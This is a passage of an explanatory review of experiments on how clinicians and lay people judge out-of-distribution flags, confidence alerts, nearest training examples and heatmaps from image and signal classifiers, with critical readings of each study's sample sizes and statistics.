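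Four of the eight doctors said they had disregarded the model's answer because of the warning. One explained, "It just made me sort of discount what the AI had to say". Discounting the answer is a reasonable reaction, but it doesn't involve checking whether the flag is correct. The study collected reactions and preferences and did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether any of the doctors distinguished correct flags from false alarms.

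A model's confidence doesn't always drop when an input is unfamiliar. The Lunit program, for example, gave a healthy infant a high score. Confidence alone is therefore not enough to identify unfamiliar inputs, although one doctor who disliked the warning felt that "the confidence really says everything that I need to know".

There are also good reasons to be cautious about the doctors' verdict, favourable or not. Radensky and colleagues picked the childlike X-rays by hand rather than with a detector, and an intensive-care nurse confirmed that they looked like children's. The X-rays came from the same collection as the model's training data, so a real detector might not have flagged them. The group also had too few wrong answers on unusual inputs, so they took an X-ray that the model had classified correctly with 73 percent confidence and presented it as a mistake made with 60 percent confidence.

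Each doctor saw the training images only once, and only when the model was wrong. No doctor saw them with a false alarm, where they could have made a needless flag look justified. The mockups showed a heatmap only with a diagnosis of pneumonia, so for these X-rays the doctors had an explanation of the flag but no heatmap to explain the prediction.

The mix of cases was also unrealistic, as Radensky and colleagues acknowledge. Eight of the 24 X-rays after the practice round had some kind of alert, far more than a doctor would see in practice. When asked what had slowed them down, three doctors named at least one alert. A 50-minute session can't show how they would feel about a warning that appeared rarely but was usually a false alarm.

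### Thirty-three radiologists and confidence alerts

Radensky and colleagues dropped the unusual-input (OOD) warning from their larger study because the radiologists in the first study had liked the alerts about very high or low confidence best, and the other alerts seemed to need much more design work. The larger study was the only part of this research that measured accuracy, so the research did not measure how OOD warnings affect accuracy.

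After three practice X-rays, 33 radiologists each judged 18 more, nine with alerts and nine without. For each X-ray, they rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they suspected pneumonia, then saw the model's answer and rated again. Each set of nine included two X-rays for which the model's confidence was very high (96 and 99 percent) and two for which it was close to chance (51 and 56 percent). In each pair, the model was right once and wrong once. The study measured how much closer the second rating was to the correct answer than the first.

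The alerts made no significant difference, whether confidence was high or low and whether the model was right or wrong. After correction for multiple tests, the p-values ranged from 0.69 to 1.0. The radiologists didn't clearly prefer the version with alerts either. Their median agreement that they would use the tool was 4 out of 7 with alerts and 3 without.

Radensky and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A confidence of 51 or 99 percent is easy to interpret, so an alert about it adds little. The alerts were also shorter than in the first study, and perhaps easier to overlook. The most important reason is probably that the X-rays were easy. The group wanted reliable reference answers, but when they asked extra radiologists to label 92 X-rays, the labels often differed, so they used only X-rays on which all five experts agreed. On average, participants were right about seven of the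 eight high- and low-confidence X-rays before they saw the model's answer, which left little for an alert to improve.

The comparison also used few X-rays per radiologist. For each combination, such as low confidence with a wrong answer, a radiologist saw one X-ray with an alert and one without, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

For these reasons, the null result is weak evidence against confidence alerts and hardly any evidence against OOD flags. The confidence alerts repeated a number already on the screen, while an OOD flag can add information that the confidence lacks. A radiologist may still not need the flag when the unusual feature is easy to see, such as a child's anatomy. It would be more useful for a less obvious feature, such as a change in the scanner's processing that affects the model but looks harmless to a person.

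### Telling people about the training data

Showing training images with a warning rests on the assumption that people judge a model's answers better if they know what it learned from. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested a version of this idea outside medicine with 175 adults. In one task, participants decided which of two photographs showed more people. In the other, they identified easily confused animals, such as leopards and jaguars.

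Every participant worked under four conditions: no advice, advice from a real image-recognition model, advice with four optional videos about the model, and advice with the same videos required. The videos lasted 15 to 45 seconds. One described the training data, and the others covered the model's design, its accuracy on similar questions and its output for the question on the screen.

Half of the advice was wrong, and half of the wrong advice was abnormal in some way. In the crowd task, the abnormal photographs were dark or blurry or contained artifacts. In the animal task, the photographs were ordinary, but the model's output was abnormal because it gave both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities. Only the crowd task therefore resembles a case with an unusual input. The table shows how often people went against the advice.

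| | Crowds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 9.6% | 9.3% |
| Wrong advice, nothing abnormal | 30.3% | 15.4% |
| Wrong advice, something abnormal | 40.6% | 28.4% |

People were more willing to reject wrong advice when a crowd photograph was visibly bad, but they still followed it about 59 percent of the time. Without advice, they had answered 72 percent of all crowd questions correctly, so many of them must have given up an answer they would have got right alone.

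The information about the training data did not cause this extra caution. The table compares types of question and includes people who had no videos. If anything, the videos made people more likely to follow the advice. In the crowd task, agreement with the advice was 8 percentage points higher with compulsory videos than with advice alone. When nothing looked abnormal, people who watched the training-data video during a question followed wrong advice significantly more often than people who hadn't watched it. For abnormal cases, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. None of the four videos improved accuracy when the advice was wrong.

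Part of the explanation may be that the training-data video was the same for every question in a task, so viewers had to work out for themselves whether each photograph resembled the training data. This mattered because three of the four sets of crowd photographs came from different sources than the model's training photographs, including cameras around a plaza in Venice. Yet viewers' trust didn't even follow the model's stated accuracy, which ranged from 72 to 93 percent across these sets. The typical X-rays in the pneumonia mockups had the same weakness as the video, because they described the training data without comparing it with the case being judged.

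Suresh and colleagues also found hints that the effect of information depends on who receives it. In the animal task, after watching the video about the model's output, participants who did well on a test of maths and logic tended to reject abnormal wrong advice more often, while those who did badly tended to reject it less often. Most of these differences were not significant, but they fit the expectation that reviewers with the right background benefit more from an explanation.

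The results only partly apply to flags. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, the models are now old, and no detector raised an alert. The abnormal cases also always came with wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected *correct* advice on a dark photograph just as readily. Doing so would be equivalent to accepting a false alarm.

People can see for themselves that a dark or blurry photograph is a reason for doubt, but many unusual inputs have no such visible sign. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites an experiment in which Chiang and Yin found that people relied on an AI *more* for out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. People may become careful when an input looks wrong but rely on the AI when it only looks difficult. If so, reviewers would most need a flag, and the reason for it, when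 an input looks difficult but not wrong.

### A score without a reason

The simplest way to report a detector's result is to show a number. In 2021, researchers tried this with three health tools that classified skin lesions from photographs, lung sounds from recordings and Parkinson's disease from motion data. They converted an out-of-distribution score into a "confidence score" and showed it beside each tool's result.

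Participants first read what each tool was for, what results it could give and how accurate it was. They then saw an input and its result, with or without the confidence score, and answered questions about how trustworthy the result was and how it would affect a medical decision. To explore whether participants had learned what the tool could handle, the study then asked them to choose inputs they expected to get a high score. When the score was shown, people trusted only results with a high score for medical decisions and disregarded those with a low one.

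So a bare number can change which results people act on, with no training examples, highlights or written reason. But the participants responded to the score itself, and following a score leads to good decisions only if the score is reliable. The same researchers tested three detectors, with the threshold set so that 95 percent of ordinary inputs would pass, and found uneven results. For the skin tool, the best detector caught every photograph of a face, but no detector caught more than 26 percent of the skin-lesion photographs from a different collection. For the lung tool, the best detector caught 98 percent of recordings of general sounds but only 46 percent of lung sounds from another stethoscope collection. Detection for the Parkinson's tool was much better, at about 99 percent or more on all three sets of unusual inputs.

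A face is obviously not a close-up of a mole, but a skin photograph from an unfamiliar source is harder to recognise as unusual, and about three in four would have passed as ordinary. Some of these may have been inputs the model could handle, so passing them would have done no harm. But if the model was wrong, a high score would have encouraged the user to believe it, and the user would have had no way to check it from the number alone.

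The format of a confidence number also matters. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) studied how laypeople use a model's confidence when screening for skin cancer. Participants judged 3 melanomas and 12 harmless moles, and the model was right about 12 of the 15. They gave an answer, saw the model's prediction and could then change it. One group saw no confidence, a second saw the model's raw probability, and a third saw a calibrated probability, which matches how often the model is right on similar images. A fourth saw the calibrated figure as a frequency, in the style of "9 out of 10 similar cases".

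Cao and colleagues found that calibrating the model's probability made no significant difference to how well people chose when to rely on the model. Presenting the probability as a frequency helped people adjust their reliance and made them less likely to stick with their first opinion. They tested the model's own confidence, not an out-of-distribution score, but the result suggests that a reviewer may find "wrong in about 9 of 10 cases like this" more useful than a detector's raw distance of 4.12.

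Calculating a frequency requires similar cases with known answers. Cao and colleagues had these because all their images came from one collection. No such cases exist for a new kind of input, and a frequency calculated from ordinary inputs would be misleading. A hospital could still collect frequencies for unusual inputs that keep coming back, much like Shin and colleagues' counts for children.

### Warnings that improved people's predictions

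The clearest evidence that a warning about unusual inputs can help comes from outside medicine. In *Warnings and Endorsements* (2024), DiSorbo, Ferreira, Balakrishnan and Tong asked people to adjust an AI's numerical predictions. They were concerned that people adjust every prediction by a similar amount, although outliers, the inputs that don't represent the training data, need larger adjustments. Suppose, as an invented example, that an algorithm underestimates delivery times by 2 hours for ordinary orders and by 20 hours for exceptionally large ones. Someone who adds 8 hours to every estimate will be 6 hours too high on ordinary orders and 12 hours too low on large ones.

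An online experiment confirmed this tendency. People who saw both ordinary inputs and outliers ended up 143 to 176 percent further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one type. A second experiment added a warning when an input's values were outliers, which reduced the distance by 35 percent on average. An "endorsement", which told people that an input was ordinary, reduced it by 28 percent. Both together reduced it by 49 percent. The benefits persisted in a third experiment, where some inputs were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

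Considerable error remained. If the first two experiments are comparable, people given both messages would be about 24 to 41 percent further from the best prediction than people who never faced a mixture.

One likely reason warnings worked here, when the radiologists' alerts made no difference, is that the outliers in this experiment did need a larger adjustment, so the warning was relevant to the decision. A flag on a child's X-ray may not be. The participants also had more room to improve than the radiologists, who were usually right without help. And people who adjust a number can change it a little or a lot in response to a warning, while a reviewer has to accept or override a flag.

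The success of endorsements suggests that tools could tell reviewers when an input is ordinary as well as when it is unusual. This would be risky with a detector that misses many unusual inputs. The skin-lesion detectors, for example, would have endorsed most of the photographs from the unfamiliar collection as ordinary.

DiSorbo and colleagues compared giving people a warning with giving them none. Their experiment therefore supports showing flags, but it doesn't isolate the effect of explaining them.

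### The missing comparison

A short search of preprints, PubMed and the web found no newer trial of OOD warnings with clinicians. It also found no experiment measuring how accurately people accept or override such flags with and without an explanation, though a longer search might uncover one. Choi and colleagues described the problem of explaining detectors' decisions as "largely unexplored" in 2022, and most work since then has been on methods. Researchers have tested nearest examples with people, for instance on heartbeats, but to explain predictions rather than OOD flags.

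Developers are building tools that combine a detector with explanations. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes one that shows heatmaps for its diagnoses and has a check that rejects unsuitable images. In a test on 50 brain scans and 50 other images (photographs, X-rays and non-medical pictures), the check was right about 99 of the 100. Its one error was rejecting a brain scan, which gives a false-positive rate of 2 percent.

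These figures are less impressive than they look. If one upload in 1,000 is the wrong type of image, a 2 percent false-positive rate produces about 20 false alarms for every correct flag. A person could confirm or dismiss most of those flags at a glance, with or without an explanation, because a photograph looks nothing like a brain scan. A reviewer might need help with brain CT scans and MRI scans with artifacts, which the paper names as harder tests for the future.

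Some medical models classify an image by comparing it with stored prototypes, which they can also show to the user as examples. According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of such models, when an image resembles none of the prototypes, the model may still match it to an unrelated one. In 98 of the 101 main studies, the models store each prototype as a fixed point, so the distance to it does not reflect how much normal images vary. The survey leaves open whether these models can recognise out-of-distribution inputs and abstain without making their explanations worse.

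An experiment that compares flags with and without explanations would need many more false alarms than the doctors saw in the pneumonia study. There, each of the eight doctors saw one false alarm with an unusual-input warning, which makes eight decisions in total. Suppose that reviewers correctly override 70 percent of false alarms when they see only the flag, and 80 percent when they also see the nearest training examples. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of decisions n for each version of the display is

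n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The experiment would need about as many decisions on correct flags to find out whether the examples also lead reviewers to override them. With 33 radiologists using both versions, this comes to about 36 flagged X-rays each, twice as many as in the confidence study. The real number would be somewhat higher because one person's decisions tend to be alike.

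That is a manageable amount of work for a radiologist. Finding the right X-rays would be harder. The confidence study kept only cases on which every expert agreed, which left its radiologists little room to improve. Radensky and colleagues recommend cases that experts agree on but consider difficult. When experts' first readings of a child's X-ray differ, a later scan or the course of the illness could sometimes supply a reliable answer.

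## Nearest training examples: heartbeats and photographs

In most experiments with nearest training examples, people see an input, the model's answer and a few training examples, and decide whether to believe the answer. Reviewing a flag is similar, because both tasks involve stopping the model's wrong answers and keeping its right ones. Rejecting an answer is like accepting a flag, and believing it is like overriding one. The main difference is that a flag warns the reviewer that something may be wrong, and the people in these experiments had no such warning.

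### Fifty similar heartbeats

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a curve. Harini Suresh led both the experiment with crowd photographs and *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021), a study of how doctors use explanations of an ECG model. The model sorts single heartbeats into four types: normal, supraventricular and ventricular (irregular beats named after the part of the heart where they start), and "fusion" beats, which combine a normal and a ventricular beat. Eleven physicians and three medical students thought aloud while judging beats in a video call.

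One display showed the patient's beat next to a row of 50 dots. The dots stood for the training beats that the model represents as most similar to it, ordered from most to least similar and coloured by type. Selecting part of the row drew their curves on top of each other, starting with the closest five. Similar beats looked like a single line, while dissimilar ones made a tangle. A bar chart counted the beats of each type among the 50, and the most common type was the model's prediction.

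The comparison display showed the predicted type and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the curve that mattered most for the prediction. The highlights came from LIME, a common method that varies an input and measures how the prediction changes. A third display showed the neighbours alongside an editor, which let participants stretch, compress, amplify or dampen the beat and see how its neighbours changed.

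Participants judged 12 beats with each display, three of each type, and the model was wrong about four of them. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

| | Highlights | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions (8 beats) | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions (4 beats) | 73% | 48% | 50% |

When participants saw neighbours, they agreed less with wrong predictions and slightly more with right ones. We would expect this if the neighbours helped people verify the model and didn't just make them more trusting or more suspicious. Participants who didn't agree with a wrong prediction often wanted more information about the signal or the patient before deciding, rather than rejecting it outright. That would also be a sensible response to a correct flag.

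The sample is very small. With four wrong predictions per display, the drop from 73 to 48 percent amounts to one beat per participant, or about 14 decisions out of 56. The study gives the spread between participants (standard deviations of 23 and 27 points) but no significance test. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.23² + 0.27²) / 14) ≈ 0.095

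The difference of 0.25 is about 2.6 times as large, so it probably isn't due to chance variation between participants. But this calculation treats the beats as fixed, and four beats can't represent all the ways a model goes wrong. If the wrong predictions happened to be less plausible in one display than in the other, that alone could explain much of the gap. With highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with right ones, which suggests the choice of beats mattered a lot.

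The participants' comments make the result more credible. With highlights, seven of the 14 leaned towards the correct type at first and then persuaded themselves that the model's wrong answer was right. One physician started to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had classified it as normal, and then found features that a normal beat would have. The highlights did little to prevent this because they showed which sections of the beat influenced the model's answer, but not which features of those sections did. One participant asked whether a highlighted section mattered for its height or its width.

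The neighbours let participants compare the beat with examples of each type. In one case, most of the 50 neighbours were normal, so the model predicted a normal beat. A participant noticed that the normal neighbours had a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike, while the supraventricular neighbours and the patient's beat did not. The participant rejected the prediction and chose the correct type. This worked because the 50 neighbours included several types and a physician knows what a missing P-wave means.

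### When the neighbours look wrong

Most importantly for flags, when a beat's neighbours looked nothing like it, participants had trouble understanding why the model treated them as similar. One participant thought that neighbours labelled as ventricular looked normal and said, "I don't know what to make of this". All participants gave the prediction less weight when the overlaid curves varied a lot, so they noticed the mismatch. But it did not occur to them that the training data might contain few beats like the one they were judging.

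The heartbeat study suggests that this was part of the problem. Normal beats made up 89.3 percent of the data and supraventricular beats 2.7 percent. In testing, the model correctly classified 99.6 percent of the normal beats but only 70.5 percent of the supraventricular ones. Participants hadn't thought of the imbalance until the researchers explained it at the end of the session, but they then understood why it would lead to poor neighbours.

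People reviewing flags face the same situation more often, because a detector based on nearest neighbours raises a flag when the match is poor. A reviewer who thinks the detector has failed to find similar examples could stop trusting it and dismiss a correct flag.

The display's design may have made the misunderstanding more likely. The dots showed only the order of the neighbours, so the closest one had the same position whether it was almost identical to the patient's beat or very different. The designers considered spacing the dots by distance but decided against it because the distance would mean nothing to a physician and the dots tended to overlap. These are good reasons for leaving out a raw number, but the display then had no direct sign that an input was far from all the training data. A statement such as "99 percent of training beats have closer matches than this one" would provide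 that sign to people who don't know the distance scale.

Strange neighbours can have causes other than rarity. The experts who labelled the training data could also see the beats before and after each one, while the model and the participants saw a single beat, so two beats could look the same and have different labels. The model may also have learned the wrong features. If the training set had the same mix as the whole collection, 2.7 percent of its roughly 81,000 beats, or about 2,200, were supraventricular, which is more than enough to fill 50 places. Either too few of those beats were similar to this one, or the model couldn't recognise the ones that were. The display gave participants no way to tell which cause applied.

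The same weakness appeared when participants used the editor. Sometimes they changed a beat in a way that should have made it look more abnormal, but its neighbours became more normal. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned the rare types less precisely. Participants appropriately relied less on the model afterwards, but they couldn't explain what had happened. The medical students often didn't use the editor because they felt they didn't know enough to choose what to test.

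The participants could understand the explanation, but they heard it after they had finished, so the study doesn't show that it would have improved their decisions. A short briefing about rare cases may not be enough, since general videos about the training data did not help people reject wrong advice in Suresh's earlier experiment. The information would probably have to appear with the case, for instance as the number of training examples within a normal distance of it.

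None of the beats was chosen for being out of distribution. The supraventricular and fusion beats were of types included in the model's training data, although with relatively few examples. A type of beat absent from that data could have even worse neighbours and confuse people more.

### Three neighbours for a photograph

Most physicians can read an ECG, but people often must judge inputs they know less about. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared explanations on two sets of photographs. ImageNet covers 1,000 categories, many of them everyday objects, and Stanford Dogs covers 120 breeds. The model was ResNet-34, an older image classifier that labels about 73 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly.

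The 320 participants, all members of the public, saw a photograph with the model's label and confidence, and answered yes or no to whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Three groups also saw a heatmap, and a fifth also saw the three training photographs closest to the input. These neighbours all came from the category the model predicted, unlike the mixed neighbours in the heartbeat study.

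Before each question, every group saw a short definition of the predicted category and three random, clear examples of it. So even the group with only a confidence score knew roughly what a lorikeet, for example, looks like. Any effect of the neighbours comes from seeing examples similar to the input as well as typical ones.

The test images came in three equal groups: real photographs that the model had labelled correctly, real photographs that it had labelled wrongly, and adversarial images. An adversarial image is a photograph with small changes, calculated to make the model fail, that people hardly notice. The average accuracy for each group of participants was:

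| | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| With heatmaps (three methods) | 72.1–73.9% | 56.7–61.7% |
| With three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the neighbours were significantly better than two of the three heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues don't list the 3.7-point gain over confidence alone as significant, so it is less certain than it looks. On dog breeds, the loss of 4.5 points was significant.

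The results were probably opposite because people could see the relevant difference in the ImageNet images but not in the dog images. In one ImageNet example, the model labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. Both are colourful birds, but lorikeets have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, and three photographs of lorikeets make this obvious. In one dog image, the model labelled a Bernese mountain dog as a Gordon setter. Both breeds are large, with black and tan coats, so someone who doesn't know dogs will see three animals that look much like the one in the photograph and take them as confirmation that the label is right.

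The neighbours could also help people accept a *correct* label. One photograph showed partly hidden African hunting dogs, which the model had labelled correctly but with low confidence. The neighbours showed African hunting dogs close up, and only participants who saw these neighbours accepted the label. Neighbours could similarly help a reviewer override a false alarm when the input is an unusual view of something familiar.

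The adversarial images caused most of the trouble with dog breeds. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy on the real dog photographs alone, weighting easy and hard ones by how often they occur. On that measure, people shown neighbours did best, at 82.9 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for the model alone with a confidence threshold. On the adversarial dogs, people did best with only the confidence score, and every kind of explanation made them more likely to accept the wrong breed.

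The model was wrong on two thirds of the images, which also affects how to interpret the overall scores. A participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, and no group scored that high on dog breeds. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept labels will look harmful in such a test.

The adversarial dog photographs are the images in this experiment most similar to a difficult flag, because they look ordinary and nothing visible explains why the model failed. If a detector flagged one and showed neighbours from the predicted breed, the reviewer would see a good match and might well override a correct flag. However, most out-of-distribution inputs, unlike these photographs, are not designed to deceive the model.

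Technical knowledge did not seem to make much difference. The group repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. Six used neighbours and were right 76.7 percent of the time, about as often as the public. The other five used heatmaps and were right 68.0 percent of the time. The researchers were experts in how the explanations work, not in birds or dogs, and there were too few of them for firm conclusions.

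### Marking what matches

If people can't see the relevant difference, a display could show them where to look. A follow-up paper, *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), presents image classifiers that compare parts of photographs. Such a classifier finds the 50 training images closest to the input, re-ranks them by their five best-matching regions, and predicts the most common category among the top 20. The explanation shows up to five of these images from the predicted category, with boxes around the matching regions.

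About 60 people tested each version on ImageNet and another 60 or so on photographs of 200 bird species. The model was right on half of the images. On birds, the results for the better of the two box methods were:

| | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41% | 90% |
| Plain nearest neighbours | 33% | about 96% |
| Neighbours with boxes | 53% | 86% |

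(The 96 percent follows from that group's overall accuracy of 64.75 percent.) Plain neighbours made people trust the model more, whether or not it was right. If the same happened with flags, reviewers would override more false alarms but also dismiss more correct flags. The boxes had the opposite effect, although overall accuracy also rose, from 65.5 percent without an explanation to 69.7 percent with them.

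One weakness of these comparisons is that each row involves a different classifier with its own images and mistakes. A fairer comparison is with another group, which saw the same images and predictions as the group with boxes, but with the boxes hidden. That group's accuracy on birds was 65.7 percent, so the boxes themselves added 4 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the boxes may have helped because some marked background or uninformative regions, which showed people that the model had poor grounds for its answer. They also suggest that people rejected more errors partly because the re-ranked examples were more varied, but this can't explain the 4 points, since both groups saw the same examples.

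On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference. People without any explanation did best, at 81.6 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for people shown plain neighbours. This conflicts with the 2021 result, in which neighbours seemed to help on ImageNet. The 2022 study used different classifiers and images, which could explain the conflict, but the conflict means the benefit of neighbours for familiar objects is not well established.

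The researchers also tested the classifiers on their own with images that are out of distribution for ImageNet, such as sketches, artworks and photographs with a deceptive sticker. Comparing an input with training images made the models slightly more accurate on every type. On the photographs with stickers, for example, a standard network was 55.0 percent accurate and the version with region matching was 59.9 percent accurate. Participants never saw these images, so it is unclear whether the boxes would help a person judge a sketch as much as an ordinary photograph of a bird.

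Marking a region can also make a mistake look reasonable. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) showed 163 people 24 photographs that a model had misclassified, plus eight it had classified correctly, which served as an attention check. Each photograph came with one similar training example. For half of the misclassified photographs, a box in both the photograph and the example marked the feature that had most influenced the model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the model's label was correct.

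For most mistakes, the ratings were low with or without boxes. The exceptions were ambiguous photographs, such as a pot pie decorated with lemons that the model had labelled "lemon". In one of the two sets of photographs, the average rating for ambiguous mistakes was 2.83 without boxes and 3.04 with them. The box on the lemon shows why the model gave its answer, which makes the answer easier to forgive. Kenny and colleagues consider this appropriate because the picture does contain a lemon. But if the task is to name the dish, the box makes people more tolerant of an error.

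The evidence for this effect is weak. Kenny and colleagues separated the ambiguous photographs only after seeing the ratings, and they used a one-sided test with a p-value of 0.036. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07, which is not significant. Everyone saw an example, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the examples themselves helped. Nearly all the photographs were mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms.

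Nguyen and colleagues drew boxes around five matching regions in each of several images, so a person could notice a poor match. Kenny and colleagues boxed only the region that best supported the model's answer. Applying this second method to a flag would mean marking whatever is most unusual in the input, which would tend to make the flag look justified whether or not the model had failed.

### Neighbours from more than one class

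Choosing other examples can also reveal a difference. If all the neighbours come from the predicted category, people can judge how well the input fits that category but not whether it would fit another one better. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore showed one neighbour from each of the model's five most likely categories. This resembles the display that Stoica and colleagues proposed for out-of-distribution inputs.

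The test used the same collection of bird photographs, with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Thirty-three people saw five neighbours from the predicted species, and 27 saw one from each of five species. In one example, the model had labelled a bird as a Caspian tern. Five photographs of Caspian terns make that label look convincing, but it is less convincing when one of the photographs shows an elegant tern, which looks much the same.

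People who saw only the predicted species rejected 22 percent of the wrong predictions, and people who saw five species rejected 49 percent. Acceptance of right predictions fell from 91 to 80 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 54.6 to 64.6 percent, but that figure depends on half of the predictions being wrong. Let q be the share of wrong predictions among those a person checks. The five-species display gains 27 points on these and loses 11 points on the rest, so it is better overall only if

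27q > 11(1 − q), or q > 0.29

The model was right on 88.6 percent of the full test set. If people checked every prediction, they would be right about 83 percent of the time when shown only the predicted species, and 76 percent with the more informative display of five species.

This result is more encouraging for flags, because a useful detector picks out inputs on which the model fails more often. Even if letting a wrong answer stand is no worse than a needless rejection, showing several classes would do more good than harm once more than about 30 percent of flags are right. If it is twice as bad, as in the skin-disease example, the threshold falls to about 17 percent. These thresholds assume that people would respond to flagged inputs as they did to birds, which nobody has measured. They also assume that one of the alternatives is worth considering. If the input belongs to a category the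 model never learned, none of the five neighbours will be right, and a reviewer may pick the most plausible of them anyway.

A more distant neighbour can be more helpful than the closest one, even within the predicted class. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants didn't know. When a model misreads a digit, its closest neighbours in the predicted class are often unusual examples that happen to look like the input. Their method picks examples that are close to the typical form of the class in the regions that matter most for recognising it. These are further from the input, and a mismatch is easier to see.

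Ninety-eight people judged 36 digits, half of them misread by the system, with either plain neighbours or the more typical examples. They rated how correct the system's readings were on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for misread digits fell from 2.83 with plain neighbours to 2.49 with typical examples, while the average for correctly read digits hardly changed (4.35 and 4.33). The share of accurate judgements rose from 65 to 70 percent, and the average time per digit fell from 15.7 to 12.9 seconds. This result is better than the trade-off with the birds because people caught more errors without becoming more suspicious of correct answers. Participants didn't find the typical examples more helpful or trust the system more, so asking users which display they prefer would not have revealed the benefit.

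The value of an example depends on what the reviewer already knows. The physicians in the pneumonia study had no use for typical X-rays, but Ford and Keane's participants had only seen a few digits at the start. Ford and Keane's experiment had no group without examples, used clean images of single digits and didn't involve flags. To check a flag, a reviewer might need both a typical example, to see what the class should look like, and the closest example, to see how near the training data come to the input, with labels to distinguish them. Ford and Keane's method doesn't address this need.

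Examples chosen to support the model's answer can mislead experts as well. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists to rate how likely lung nodules (small growths) were to be malignant. The radiologists saw the model's rating alone, with scores for attributes such as roundness, or with those scores and an example image for each attribute. The model was wrong in half of the 36 cases.

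With the example images, the radiologists were more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When it was wrong, their confidence in it also tended to rise with more explanation. Three of the six said the examples helped them determine malignancy. This is what we would expect if the examples persuaded the radiologists to agree with the model, even though they classify nodules for a living. An example of a round nodule shows the kind of shape the model labels "round", but not what a benign nodule with the same outline would look like.

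Six radiologists are too few for a firm conclusion. They also saw only a single flat image of each nodule, whereas they normally scroll through a three-dimensional scan and know the patient's history. Gallée and colleagues think the unfamiliar format may have made them easier to influence. But people reviewing unusual inputs may also be unsure of their own judgement, and so may be easily influenced too.

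### Comparing flagged inputs with each other

One study did use inputs that a detector had flagged. *DeepLens* (2023) presents a tool for developers whose language model has received a batch of unfamiliar texts. The detector flags a text when even the model's most probable answer has a low probability. The tool groups the texts by how the model represents them, lists the most frequent words in each group and highlights important words in individual texts. Users can also view flagged and ordinary texts side by side.

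Twenty-four programmers each worked on two tasks, one with the full tool and one with a version that had no groups or highlights. They had 20 minutes per task to work out what kinds of unfamiliar text the data contained. In one task, the model had learned four topics from an encyclopedia and received texts on ten others. Programmers with the full tool identified an average of 7 of the 10 new topics, while those with the reduced version identified 2.3. Programmers with the full tool also found significantly more types of unfamiliar text in the other three tasks, which involved reviews, emotions and fake news.

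Here, it helped mainly to compare flagged inputs with each other. A single text about a power play in ice hockey might look like an odd piece of science writing, but 50 texts full of "team", "game" and "players" are clearly about sport. In a hospital, a group of flagged X-rays that all show children would make the cause of the flags equally clear. The hospital could then look up how well the model does on children, so reviewers wouldn't have to work out the cause again for every patient.

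*DeepLens* supports only the narrow claim that similar examples help people recognise *why* a detector is raising flags. It did not measure whether people accept or override individual flags correctly. The programmers knew they were looking for unfamiliar data, and finding a new type counted as a success whether or not the model had answered those texts correctly. The experiment also removed the groups and the highlights together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either, although most participants relied heavily on the groups.

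### When a neighbour is evidence

A neighbour helps a reviewer judge a prediction only if the reviewer can see how it differs from the input and knows whether that difference affects the answer. The physicians could do this with the missing P-wave, but people who didn't know dog breeds couldn't, and the neighbours mostly made them feel that the prediction was confirmed.

The same applies to the child in the invented X-ray example, whose closest neighbours are two adults with enlarged hearts. For a radiologist who notices the child's short lungs, the neighbours support accepting the flag. Someone who doesn't notice them sees a wide heart next to two other wide hearts and has a reason to override the flag.

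A visible difference can also be irrelevant, as the short lungs would be if the model were looking for a broken collarbone. A reviewer might then accept a false alarm because the child looks so unlike the adults. Reviewers might instead reject a correct flag when they can't see the change that affects the model, for instance after an update to a scanner's software. The neighbours will look like a good match, and the better the match looks, the more tempted the reviewer will be to override the flag. In that case, the model's error rate on earlier images from the same scanner would be more useful, if anyone has checked those images.

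## Heatmaps of suspected defects: circuit boards and lung scans

A heatmap shows people where to look, whereas neighbouring training examples leave them to find the relevant difference themselves. On photographs of objects and dog breeds, heatmaps had little effect on people's accuracy or lowered it. The strongest evidence that they help comes from a factory.

### Forty-eight workers and 200 circuit boards

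*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. Forty-eight workers, with almost 14 years of experience on average, looked at the same 200 pictures of printed circuit boards and approved or rejected each board. They had 35 minutes in total, or about ten seconds per picture. Twenty-eight of the boards had a defect, such as a missing or wrong component.

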